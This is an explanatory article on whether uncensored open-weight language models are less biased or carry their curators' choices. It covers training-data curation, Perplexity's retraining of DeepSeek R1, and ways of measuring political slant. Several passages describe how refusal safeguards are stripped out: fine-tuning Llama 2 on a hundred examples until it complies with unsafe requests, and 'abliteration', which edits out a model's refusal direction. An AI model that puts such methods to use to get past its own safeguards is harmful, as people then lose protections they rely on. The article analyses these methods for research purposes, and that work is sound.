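# Does an uncensored, offline language model remove bias, or shift it to whoever chose the training data?

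## What does it mean to call a language model open, offline or uncensored?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the text so far, and picks one. Most people use these models through a company's website or app, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Several companies, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, also let anyone download a model and run it at home. A large community of volunteers alters these downloaded models so that they stop declining requests. People call the altered versions uncensored.

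Uncensored models appeal to people partly because they distrust the big AI companies. Huo Jingnan interviewed Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a free tool that automates uncensoring, for an NPR report that WYSU carried as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Weidmann complained that "there's this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable". The usual reply is that every model learns from text that somebody chose, and whoever alters the model makes choices too.

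"Open" describes what the maker has published, "offline" describes where the model runs, and "uncensored" describes how rarely it refuses. A model can have one of these properties without having all three. For example, a person can run Meta's Llama offline with all its trained refusals intact, while the company Venice.ai sells access to uncensored models over the internet, as 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes.

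### Weights, and running them at home

A user who downloads a language model gets mainly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Huo compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets the weights, and ordinary conversation does not change them. The download does not include the training text, although models sometimes reproduce passages from it.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose maker supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), a description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the probability of every possible next piece for any input. A closed model takes in text and returns text through a hidden procedure, which may include several models, plus processing steps before and after them.

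Running a model mainly requires memory. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which aimed to build a programming assistant that works on a desktop machine, started with a model of 7 billion weights that filled 14.19 GiB. Storing each weight less precisely, a step called quantization, shrank the model to 4.36 GiB and lowered its success rate on the paper's coding tests by only 0.61% on average. Those tests don't show whether quantization changes a model's answers on other subjects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It says the real lag may be somewhat longer, because makers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

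### Who picks the text at each stage

Developers build a language model in stages, and at each stage someone chooses what the model will learn from. Few companies publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for one family of models.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A quality filter then scored the remaining pages. The team also sorted the pages into 24 topics and set each topic's share by training many small trial models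 on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would do best on a set of tests. The tests covered subjects such as maths, code and factual questions, but did not measure political balance. The winning mixture raised science and software pages far above their natural share.

Web pages made up 76.1% of the final mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%. No one could read a collection of this size, so the curators chose its contents using rules, scores and proportions.

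The team then trained the model on a smaller, more selective set of text, heavy in maths, code and question answering. Other language models had written much of it. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that responds to requests. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, the team first collected requests, some from real users' conversations with chatbots, and trained the model to imitate example answers. Two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers the team newly generated. Next, the team trained the model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. A large version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 wrote the preferred answers and a very small version wrote the others, so this step in effect trained Olmo to answer more like the large Qwen.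 In the last step, the team rewarded the model for good answers, using another language model to grade open-ended chat.

Before using the example answers, the team discarded those whose reasoning showed too much Chinese text or reflected "Chinese political values". The team listed no filter for any other country's values. This may well have been sensible for an American institute using answers from Chinese models, but it is a political decision about training data, and outsiders know of it only because the institute wrote it down.

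Post-training uses only a small share of a model's training text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) in pretraining, 150 billion in the selective material after it, and 45 billion, less than 1% of the total, in post-training. Volume is a poor guide to influence, though, because post-training is the stage aimed directly at how the model answers people.

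Once a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of texts. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites an experiment in which 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card were enough to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused. Other people uncensor a model by editing its weights directly to suppress refusal, which requires no new training text. Hobbyists call the result an abliterated model.

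### Open weights without open data

Olmo 3 is an open-data model, which means its makers published the training text along with the weights. Most downloadable models come without their training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people often call models "open source" when the developer has released the weights but withheld the training code and datasets, and it lists Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as open-weight. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), even the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires only "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, not the data itself.

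*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, while the 14 that also gave substantial access to training data and code met 16.07. The gap is partly a result of the grouping, since access to data and code helped decide which group a release belonged to. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 reported the amount of training text, but none adequately reported which subject areas it came from. Only three of the 14 more open releases did.

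Disclosure also doesn't reliably improve with time. Meta's report on the first Llama listed its data sources and their proportions, but its later reports give only broader descriptions or categories. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of AI companies, found some high-profile developers of open models "quite opaque".

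Users have also shifted towards models that don't disclose their training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. These figures include image and speech models, so they show a general trend rather than the exact share for language models.

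A user who suspects that an open-data model is slanted can in principle search the training text for the source of an odd answer. If only the weights are available, the user can only ask the model questions and infer the source from its answers.

### What going offline changes

The most obvious gain is privacy, because a model on a laptop needs no internet connection and its developer cannot see what anyone asks it. The second is that no company can intervene while someone uses the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers add external safeguards to hosted models to detect signs of risk and intervene. A user who downloads only the weights does not get these safeguards.

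A person who downloads an ordinary model and runs it offline avoids the company's server-side filter but keeps the model's trained refusals, because post-training put them into the weights. Uncensoring is an attempt to remove those refusals.

A downloaded copy also stays the same, because the provider cannot replace it with a new version or change its behavior after a public controversy. For the same reason, models are hard to withdraw from circulation. 10a Labs found that after the account of one prolific uploader, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of its 936 repackaged models remained elsewhere. The drawback is that no one can remotely correct a downloaded model's errors or bad behavior. Its information also becomes dated. The web text used to train Olmo 3 stops at the end of 2024, so without a search tool the model can provide little information about later events.

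Running a model offline does not change what it learned in training. Given the same input and settings, the same weights produce the same probabilities on a laptop as in a data centre, apart from any effects of compression. If a model leans one way on taxation when a company hosts it, moving it to a user's own computer does not change that. The user does gain full control over the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. On a commercial service, the company usually writes at least part of that prompt.

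### How many uncensored models there are

NPR reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026.

Other counts are higher because they use broader criteria. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories (a repository is roughly one model's page) as early as September 2025, but the search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't prove that anyone removed a model's restrictions. 10a Labs counted 12,360 by March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were compressed copies of existing ones, and the rest were merged models and datasets. This split is approximate because an AI classifier sorted the repositories and no human checked the results.

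The growth figures are more reliable than any of the totals. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before Heretic appeared in November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. Actual use is harder to measure. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the whole collection, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same file many times.

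These thousands of models derive from a few model families. According to 10a Labs, 57% descend from Western models, the great majority from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or the French company Mistral's models, and 38% from Chinese ones, mostly Qwen. A handful of companies therefore chose most of the text the models were trained on, whatever volunteers did to them later.

### What "bias" might mean, and what to test

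People who call a model biased may mean different things, as the topic of immigration shows. A model is biased in what it refuses if it writes a speech in favour of open borders but declines to write one against them. It is biased in its stance if it answers every question but always favours the same side. Its framing is biased if it takes no side but writes "undocumented" where another writer would put "illegal", or always starts with the economic benefits and leaves crime or wages to the end. It can also be biased by omission if it leaves out a well-known argument or finding, which is the hardest of these for a user to notice because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

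Unequal treatment of groups is a separate matter, since it can occur when no political question is involved. Sokhansanj cites models that bring race or gender discrimination into hiring decisions, or that predict racial minorities are more likely to default on loans. A model could be even-handed about immigration policy and still mark down a job application from someone with a foreign name.

With those meanings apart, the dispute over uncensored models comes down to three claims.

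- **Uncensoring removes bias.** For refusal this is close to true by definition, although models sold as uncensored still turn down some requests. For stance, framing, omission and unequal treatment it needs evidence. Weidmann's own description of what abliteration does is modest: "It turns a model into an answering machine".
- **Uncensoring leaves inherited bias in place.** Inherited bias is whatever slant the model already had before anyone altered it. If the claim is right, an uncensored model should answer political questions much as its parent did, in the cases where the parent answered at all.
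- **Uncensoring replaces one curator's choices with another's.** Here the altered model should differ from its parent in a direction that depends on who did the altering and what they used. The claim is most plausible where the alteration involved new training text.

The second and third claims can both be true of the same model, which might keep most of its parent model's leanings and pick up a few more from its new training examples. Separating the inherited leanings from the new ones requires asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers. Counting refusals is not enough, because a model that has stopped refusing will reveal opinions that its parent never stated.

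## What does uncensoring change, and who decides what counts as bias?

If the opinions in an altered model's answers differ from those in its parent's, the difference comes from how someone altered it. People uncensor models in three main ways: fine-tuning a base model on example answers after deleting the refusals, fine-tuning a finished model on new answers to questions it didn't previously answer, or editing a finished model's weights to suppress refusal. These methods differ greatly in how much they let people add their own opinions. New answers can contain any view, whereas deleting examples can only shift the balance of those that remain.

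### Deleting the refusals

The founding statement of the uncensoring movement is a 2023 blog post by Eric Hartford. According to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz funds uncensored AI*, he is a former Microsoft software engineer and received a grant from the venture capital firm to continue his work.

In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford argues that the open chat models of the time got their slant from ChatGPT. Their makers fine-tuned a base model, such as Meta's LLaMA, on thousands of questions and answers, and the answers typically came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused some questions and, in his view, answered others with "a liberal and progressive political bias". Models trained on its answers learned to do the same. His example of a refusal comes from the training data. The question is a puzzle that asks the model to play a spy and hide the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about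 success, and the answer declines to assist with espionage. Hartford did not measure the political slant, and presented it as something anyone could observe.

He gave four reasons for building models without this inheritance. American popular culture isn't the only culture, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each have their own model. Refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. A program on someone's own computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster does. And anyone who wants to build their own values into a model needs to start with one that has no values built in, which he called composability.

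The arguments about novels and toasters concern refusal, and deleting refusals resolves them. The other two concern values, and neither is an argument for neutrality. A Republican model and a Muslim model would both be deliberately slanted, and the user would pick one. Hartford even thought OpenAI's alignment (the values and limits that a company trains into a model) was "actually pretty good" for a public chatbot, but he mostly objected to everyone else having to accept it too.

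He went further and set out to "identify and remove as many refusals and biased answers" as he could, keep the rest, and repeat the original training. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but biased answers are not. A reader raised the problem in the comments: "Wouldn't you just give it another (your) bias in some other direction?"

The person running the filter can't delete an answer as biased without some idea of what an unbiased answer would have been, and that idea can only come from their own judgement.

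The filter was much cruder than that exchange suggests. In May 2023, Willison's *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* examined what Hartford had removed from the training examples for WizardLM, one of the models he uncensored. The original set held 70,000 pairs of instructions and answers, which WizardLM's makers had generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hartford's version, confusingly named "unfiltered", held 54,974. The cleaning script dropped any answer that contained a string from a long list, which included "I cannot assist", "I'm sorry," and "I am an AI", but also "respectful" and "morally". Some of the 15,026 deletions looked accidental to Willison. One deleted answer had apologised only because the user asked for the most frequent digit in a text without supplying the text.

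Somebody chose those words, and "respectful" and "morally" also appear in answers that aren't refusals. The filter would remove an answer on whether a war was morally justified, or advice on writing a respectful letter of complaint. But the strings Willison quotes would do little to filter out political stances. An answer that argues for higher taxes without apologising or moralising would stay in the training data. OpenAI's model also wrote the answers that remained, so if it had the slant Hartford described, the uncensored WizardLM still learned from it.

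Deletion does seem to remove refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, drew 500 answers from each of ten datasets and searched them for 227 refusal phrases. It found none in the one dataset labelled as de-aligned, against an average of 58 in the seven ordinary ones. But this is a single dataset, and a phrase search will understate the refusals left in any dataset that was cleaned by searching for phrases.

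On the page for his model *WizardLM 33B V1.0 Uncensored*, Hartford wrote that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs", so no model is "truly uncensored". A user later complained that a model in his Dolphin series, built on a base model from Mistral, still declined to explain how to make an illegal drug. In that discussion, *Model is not uncensored*, Hartford replied that "uncensored" meant only that his example answers contained no refusals. He added that the base model had its own "bias and inherent beliefs that I can't 'undo'", and that training it to answer everything would take many examples of unethical answers, which he was unwilling to supply.

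The user wasn't convinced, and pointed out that the raw Mistral model did not refuse, which suggested that some of the reluctance came from Hartford's data. Neither of them tested this. A base model only continues text, so its lack of refusals is weak evidence about how it will behave once it has been trained to answer questions. But if Hartford is right about the base model, his composability argument is weaker, because there is no blank model to start from.

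At least three parties influence a model like WizardLM Uncensored. Meta chose the pretraining text, OpenAI's model wrote the example answers, and Hartford, who probably had the least influence, decided which of those answers to remove.

### Writing new answers

Hartford could filter WizardLM's training examples because they were public. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 but not its training data, so anyone who wanted to change its answers on Chinese politics needed another method.

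Few of those answers were refusals. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models had not flagged as unsafe. Of these, 2.7% produced an outright refusal, while the other 97.3% produced a stock statement favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. In the terms used earlier, R1's censorship was overwhelmingly a matter of stance, so removing refusals would have changed very little of it.

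Perplexity, an American AI search company, replaced the answers instead. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, whose name recalls the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces the company's account of the work. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. The company then built a multilingual classifier for those topics and used it to pick out 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let it train on them. Perplexity produced a factual answer to each prompt, with step-by-step reasoning in R1's usual style, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It then fine-tuned R1 on the results.

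This gives the curator far more power than a list of forbidden words does. Perplexity's experts decided which subjects needed correcting, and the company decided which answers were correct. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges, but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that it did not disclose where it got them. Outsiders can't read the answers the model learned from, although they can question the finished model.

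Perplexity's choice of topics also defined what counted as bias. The company targeted what Beijing censors, which is reasonable given R1's problems. The retraining was not aimed at slant in general, such as any leanings R1 might have on American gun laws.

Yet on the download page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity says without qualification that the model "provides unbiased, accurate, and factual information". In the test reported there, human annotators and AI judges rated answers to more than 1,000 prompts on sensitive topics for evasion and for "overly sanitized" content. They rated 100% of R1 1776's answers uncensored, while the original R1 had censored about 85% of the sensitive queries. Scores on maths and language benchmarks hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model stopped evading sensitive questions, but not that its answers are unbiased or accurate, because a model that answered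 every question with crude anti-Chinese propaganda could also have scored 100%.

### What outside tests of R1 1776 found

Naseh and colleagues ran all their prompts through R1 1776 and got no refusals or stock statements, which supports Perplexity's main result. To check how good the new answers were, they compared them with answers from the original R1, obtained with a prompting technique of their own. They used two OpenAI models to judge which answer was more accurate on a sample of 600 prompts. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%.

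For example, R1 1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 rated both claims false and rated the original R1's answer better. That answer traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and described him as a signatory of the charter. R1 1776's errors make Qin more central to the best-known episodes of Chinese dissent. One might expect this kind of mistake from a model trained on thousands of new examples about censored Chinese topics, but a single case can't establish a pattern.

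Naseh and colleagues also tested Perplexity's claim to have reduced bias. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the original R1 or Perplexity's version, R1 1776, gave answers closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. GPT-4.1 rated the original closer in about 70% of cases. R1 1776 may have overcorrected, replacing one slant with another, or it may have invented more details, which would also make its answers less like o3-mini's. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and it used OpenAI models as both judge and reference. The researchers were also comparing Perplexity's model with their own technique, so they had some stake in the outcome.

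Calling a model "less biased" means that it is closer to a standard somebody picked. Hartford treated an OpenAI model as the source of the bias he wanted to remove, and two years later Naseh and colleagues used one as their standard of neutrality. Both choices are defensible, since Hartford was worried about American politics and Naseh and colleagues were studying Chinese censorship. They also used three American models to select their prompts, keeping only questions that none of the three flagged, so a restriction that American companies share could not show up as censorship.

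Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that compressing an uncensored model can bring back its refusals. They built a program that gets a model to name subjects it avoids, then checks each one by asking for help with it. They ran it on a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. At full precision, the model discussed Tiananmen and the other sensitive subjects freely. When compressed to 8 bits per weight, it refused ten clusters of topics, and when asked to explain Tiananmen Square, it gave the same refusal as the original R1.

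A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed version but had been running the compressed one on its own service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's service and got no refusals, possibly because they ran their prompts after the fix.

This result is awkward for people who run models at home, because most of the uncensored models on Hugging Face are compressed copies. It also suggests that Perplexity's new answers had narrowly outweighed R1's censorship without erasing it, so rounding the weights could bring it back. The finding comes from one model and one method of compression, so other uncensored models may well survive compression better.

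### Editing the weights

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and refusal depends largely on one pattern in those numbers, called a direction. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) describes abliteration as a small edit to the model's weights that removes this direction. The person making the edit estimates the direction from harmful and harmless requests, then tests the model on the same kinds of requests to check that it no longer refuses.

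The edit reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the two lists. With ordinary lists, that judgement covers only which requests count as harmful. Nobody has to decide what a fair answer about Taiwan would be, so nobody checks whether the model gives one. That could miss a lot, because R1's stock statements are answers, and an edit aimed at refusals may leave them in place.

Uncensoring can target politics directly. A forum post, *Developer releases ShrimpMoss, a dataset designed to abliterate Chinese censorship*, reproduces the description of a set of prompts made for this purpose. The developer sorted them into a "bad" group, likely to trigger censorship or propaganda in Chinese models, and a "good" group for comparison. The sorting is a political judgement, because someone has to decide which of a model's usual answers are propaganda and which are merely opinions they don't share.

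Whoever writes such a list can't write the replacement. Perplexity could teach R1 a particular account of Tiananmen, but someone who edits the weights has to accept whatever account the model produces once the suppressed pattern is gone, and that account draws on text that DeepSeek or Alibaba chose. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) mentions targeted edits of R1 that reportedly ended its refusals on political questions while largely preserving its benchmark scores. The paper describes R1's censorship as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence". If that is right, an editor can remove much of the censorship and still not have a neutral model.

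## How can anyone tell whether a local model is biased?

To compare an altered model with its parent, researchers measure how each one leans, using four main methods. They give the model a political questionnaire, grade text it writes freely, read the probabilities it assigns to particular words, or present it with pairs of opposing statements. The same model can look much more slanted on one test than on another.

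### Political questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian. Studies have usually placed chatbots on the libertarian left.

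*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) reviewed 12 papers that had used the Political Compass Test on language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to force the model to pick an answer. Without such a prompt, the most compliant of the ten models it tested gave usable answers to only about three quarters of the propositions, and four gave none. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

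A tester usually has to force a choice to get a score, and that choice may not match what the model writes when it can answer freely. Röttger and colleagues removed the four multiple-choice options and asked two models for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing. Around two thirds of the changes on economic questions moved the answer to the right, so the multiple-choice test had made both models look more left-wing than their writing did.

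Small changes in wording also affected the score. Asking GPT-3.5 to state its opinion of the propositions, instead of asking how it perceives them, moved its score by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, which people can run at home. They used 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format for each model and compression level. Language, wording and answer format all still shifted the scores.

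They also reconstructed the website's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers, which let them calculate how a model that ignored the questions would score. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would get a social score of +4.36 on a scale from -10 to +10, which looks clearly authoritarian. If the tester varies the order of the options and averages the results, the same model scores exactly in the centre and looks moderate. The smallest Gemma scored near the centre, and its individual answers leaned left or right no more consistently than chance. A central score from a small model may therefore only mean that the model can't do the test.

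Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on political and non-political texts. Fine-tuning often shifted the models' scores, and non-political text shifted them about as often as political text. So if a hobbyist uncensors a model by fine-tuning it to stop refusing requests, and its compass score changes, the change alone doesn't show that the new examples were politically slanted.

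Questionnaires can still be useful. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. The paraphrasing experiment gives this some support, since both models stayed on the libertarian left under every wording. A questionnaire may well show which side of the centre a capable chat model falls on, but it is much less reliable for measuring how far from the centre the model is or predicting what it will write about a particular issue.

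### Why base models are harder to test

Base models give especially erratic answers, because nobody has trained them to answer questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models, most of them base models, 25 questions from a US census survey. The models tended to pick whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged the results over every order of the options, the base models chose each option almost equally often, whatever the question.

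If a model's answers are close to random, it will appear to agree most with whichever group of people is most evenly divided. This can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the model represents that group.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found that the political leanings of base models were unstable even in free-text responses. The base version of Llama 2 was moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion, and strongly right-wing when the prompt asked it to "please respond". Anyone who uses a base model to show what a chatbot was like before its maker trained it to be polite should try many prompts before concluding that it has a political leaning.

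### Grading what the model writes

Free-text answers are closer to what people use models for, but someone has to judge what position each answer takes. Another model can do this well if the question is simple. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 sort answers into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and its labels matched their own almost perfectly on 200 answers. The choice of grader still needs checking. Faulborn and colleagues found a standard classifier inadequate and had to train it on answers they had labelled by hand. Even then, they discarded the third of the answers on which it was least certain.

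Judging fairness is harder than judging agreement. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for and against 14 topics in 16 languages. A grading model then judged whether each pair of opposing requests had received equally helpful answers. Three graders from different developers rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs even-handed, so the strictest found about five times as many lopsided pairs as the most lenient. But they agreed that the lopsided pairs were mainly about gender, immigration and climate change, and on which side got more help. A grader's overall percentage therefore means little by itself, and comparing topics using the same grader is more informative.

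The researchers also asked for neutral passages and measured where these fell between the model's own arguments for and against. Differences between passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language made up 88% of the variation. These differences remained when the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so most of them came from the wording of the request. A single answer, such as a screenshot on social media, is therefore weak evidence of a model's usual position. The method could also miss some bias because the model supplies both ends of the scale, so a model that argues one side weakly could still appear neutral.

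### Reading the probabilities

A tester can also ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability the model gives to "yes" before it writes anything. This distinguishes a firm answer from a near-tie. Two models may both answer "yes", one with a probability of 0.51 and the other with 0.99.

Users of local models have an advantage here, because commercial services often reveal only a few of these probabilities or none. But the method covers only the start of an answer, so it misses any explanation or qualification that would have followed.

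Yes-or-no questions also introduce bias. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked, a habit called acquiescence, and a model can similarly tend to answer "yes" to everything. Some models tend to answer "no" instead. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on legal texts. In English, all five gave more negative answers when he turned a choice between two options into a yes-or-no question. Four of them also answered "no" more often when he asked whether they *disagreed*, which contradicted their other answers. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Since the tendency varies between models and languages, a tester can't correct for it by adjusting all results by the same amount.

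### Asking about both sides

A better solution is to ask about both sides and subtract. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, uses pairs of opposing statements. For example, one statement is "Taiwan is not under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic of China" and its opposite is "Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic of China". He puts each statement to the model in three phrasings, averages the probability of "yes", and calculates:

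paired score = average "yes" to Taiwan's side − average "yes" to Beijing's side

A score of +1 means the model always affirms Taiwan's side and rejects Beijing's, and -1 means the reverse. If a model becomes more willing to answer "yes" to both sides by the same amount, the score does not change.

Bolt, a model from the American chip company NVIDIA, is small enough to run on one high-end home graphics card. Ko compared the original with an abliterated version, using 16 pairs about Taiwan's status and three about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The figures below are for questions in Traditional Chinese characters, which people use in Taiwan.

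| | Original Bolt | Abliterated Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Average "yes" to Taiwan's side | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Average "yes" to Beijing's side | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Paired score | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| "Is Taiwan a country?" | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| "Is Taiwan part of the PRC?" | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The paired score moved by only 0.05. (Subtracting the rounded figures for the original model gives 0.53, but Ko used unrounded ones.) The edit mostly made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. Someone who asked only whether Taiwan is a country would have seen the probability of "yes" more than double, and might have concluded that abliteration had freed the model from Chinese censorship, while someone who asked only whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic could have concluded the opposite. Even the remaining 0.05 may not be a change of stance, because the same general push towards "yes" can move a probability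 near the middle of the scale, such as 0.62, further than one close to zero, such as 0.09.

Ko made this mistake himself in a pilot that asked 15 questions once each. The abliterated Bolt switched to "yes" on whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, and he took this as a sign that training had hidden a pro-Beijing leaning in the original. The full test didn't support that. The original was close to a tie on that wording, and under two other wordings both versions gave "yes" a probability below 0.1.

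Subtraction also hides information, because a score near zero can mean that the model affirms both statements, rejects both, or is undecided. In Traditional Chinese, for example, the original Bolt rejected both "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" and "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China". The two averages are therefore worth reporting alongside the score. The test also doesn't measure framing or omission, only stance.

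### Control questions and other languages

A low score could also mean that the model is bad at the task or the language, which control questions help to rule out. Ko included three control pairs with the same form as the Taiwan pairs, but about countries whose status is not disputed in this way, such as whether New Zealand has its own elected government or Australia governs it. Every model scored at least 0.92 on the control pairs in English and both Chinese scripts.

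The original Bolt's scores on Taiwan's status changed sharply with the script, which an English-only test would have missed. It scored +0.58 in Traditional Chinese and +0.57 in English, but only +0.05 in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, even though a program had converted the text character by character without changing its content. Poor reading of Simplified Chinese can't explain the drop, because the model's control scores barely changed.

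Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar effect across many more topics. Apart from variation caused by wording, the language of the prompt accounted for about five times as much of the difference in models' neutral passages as the choice of model did. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a tester can't apply a single correction for, say, Spanish. However, all the models received the same translations, so some of the effect may come from the translators' choice of words. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language often moved compass scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a 20-point scale. They regard this as measurement drift and see little sign of a separate political outlook in each language.

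Refusals can distort a comparison too. *Poli-Bias* (2026) measured how evenly seven models treated pairs of countries, and found that all seven were less even-handed on the main pairs than on the control pairs. Leaving out the pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially improved the results of two Qwen models. On such a test, an uncensored model could look fairer than the model it was made from because it answers more often, even if its opinions are the same. A fair comparison uses only questions that both versions answered.

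### The person who writes the test

Whoever writes the statements decides what the two sides are and how to describe them. Ko took most of his statements from an existing benchmark, which usually called the state "Taiwan". When he rewrote them to say "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the name its government uses, and named the People's Republic in full, every model's average score rose in every script, by 0.10 to 0.33. In Simplified Chinese, the original Bolt's score rose from +0.05, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, to a statistically significant +0.24. The same model therefore looked undecided in the first test and seemed to lean towards Taiwan in the second. Both Bolt versions still scored above both Qwen versions, so, as with the graders, the comparison between models was more stable than the absolute scores.

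Scoring rules can distort results more. An earlier benchmark by Ko, and the one it was based on, failed answers that contained certain pro-Beijing phrases, unless the answer attributed the claim to Beijing in one of a few accepted ways. Ko applied both sets of rules to 1,152 written answers from his new study, and half failed at least one set. The rules worked for the original Qwen model, since 206 of its 211 failed answers did assert Beijing's position. But 64 of the original Bolt's 89 failed answers did not. Many of these only reported what Beijing claims, in wording the exceptions didn't cover. Others said that Taiwan is *not* part of the People's Republic, and failed because that sentence contains a forbidden phrase.

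So the rules mostly mis-scored the models closest to the position they were meant to reward. Under the older benchmark's strictest rule, one failure on a core question reduces the total to zero, and every model would have scored zero. An AI assistant classified the failed answers and no second rater checked its classifications, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the examples clearly show the fault.

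Ko says openly that he considers the Republic of China a state and not part of the People's Republic. He proposes its constitution as the reference for factual questions and accepts that this isn't neutral either. Although his own main score mixes facts and opinions, he recommends scoring them separately, because getting Taiwan's national day wrong is a factual error, whereas favouring unification is a political opinion.

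### What a user can test at home

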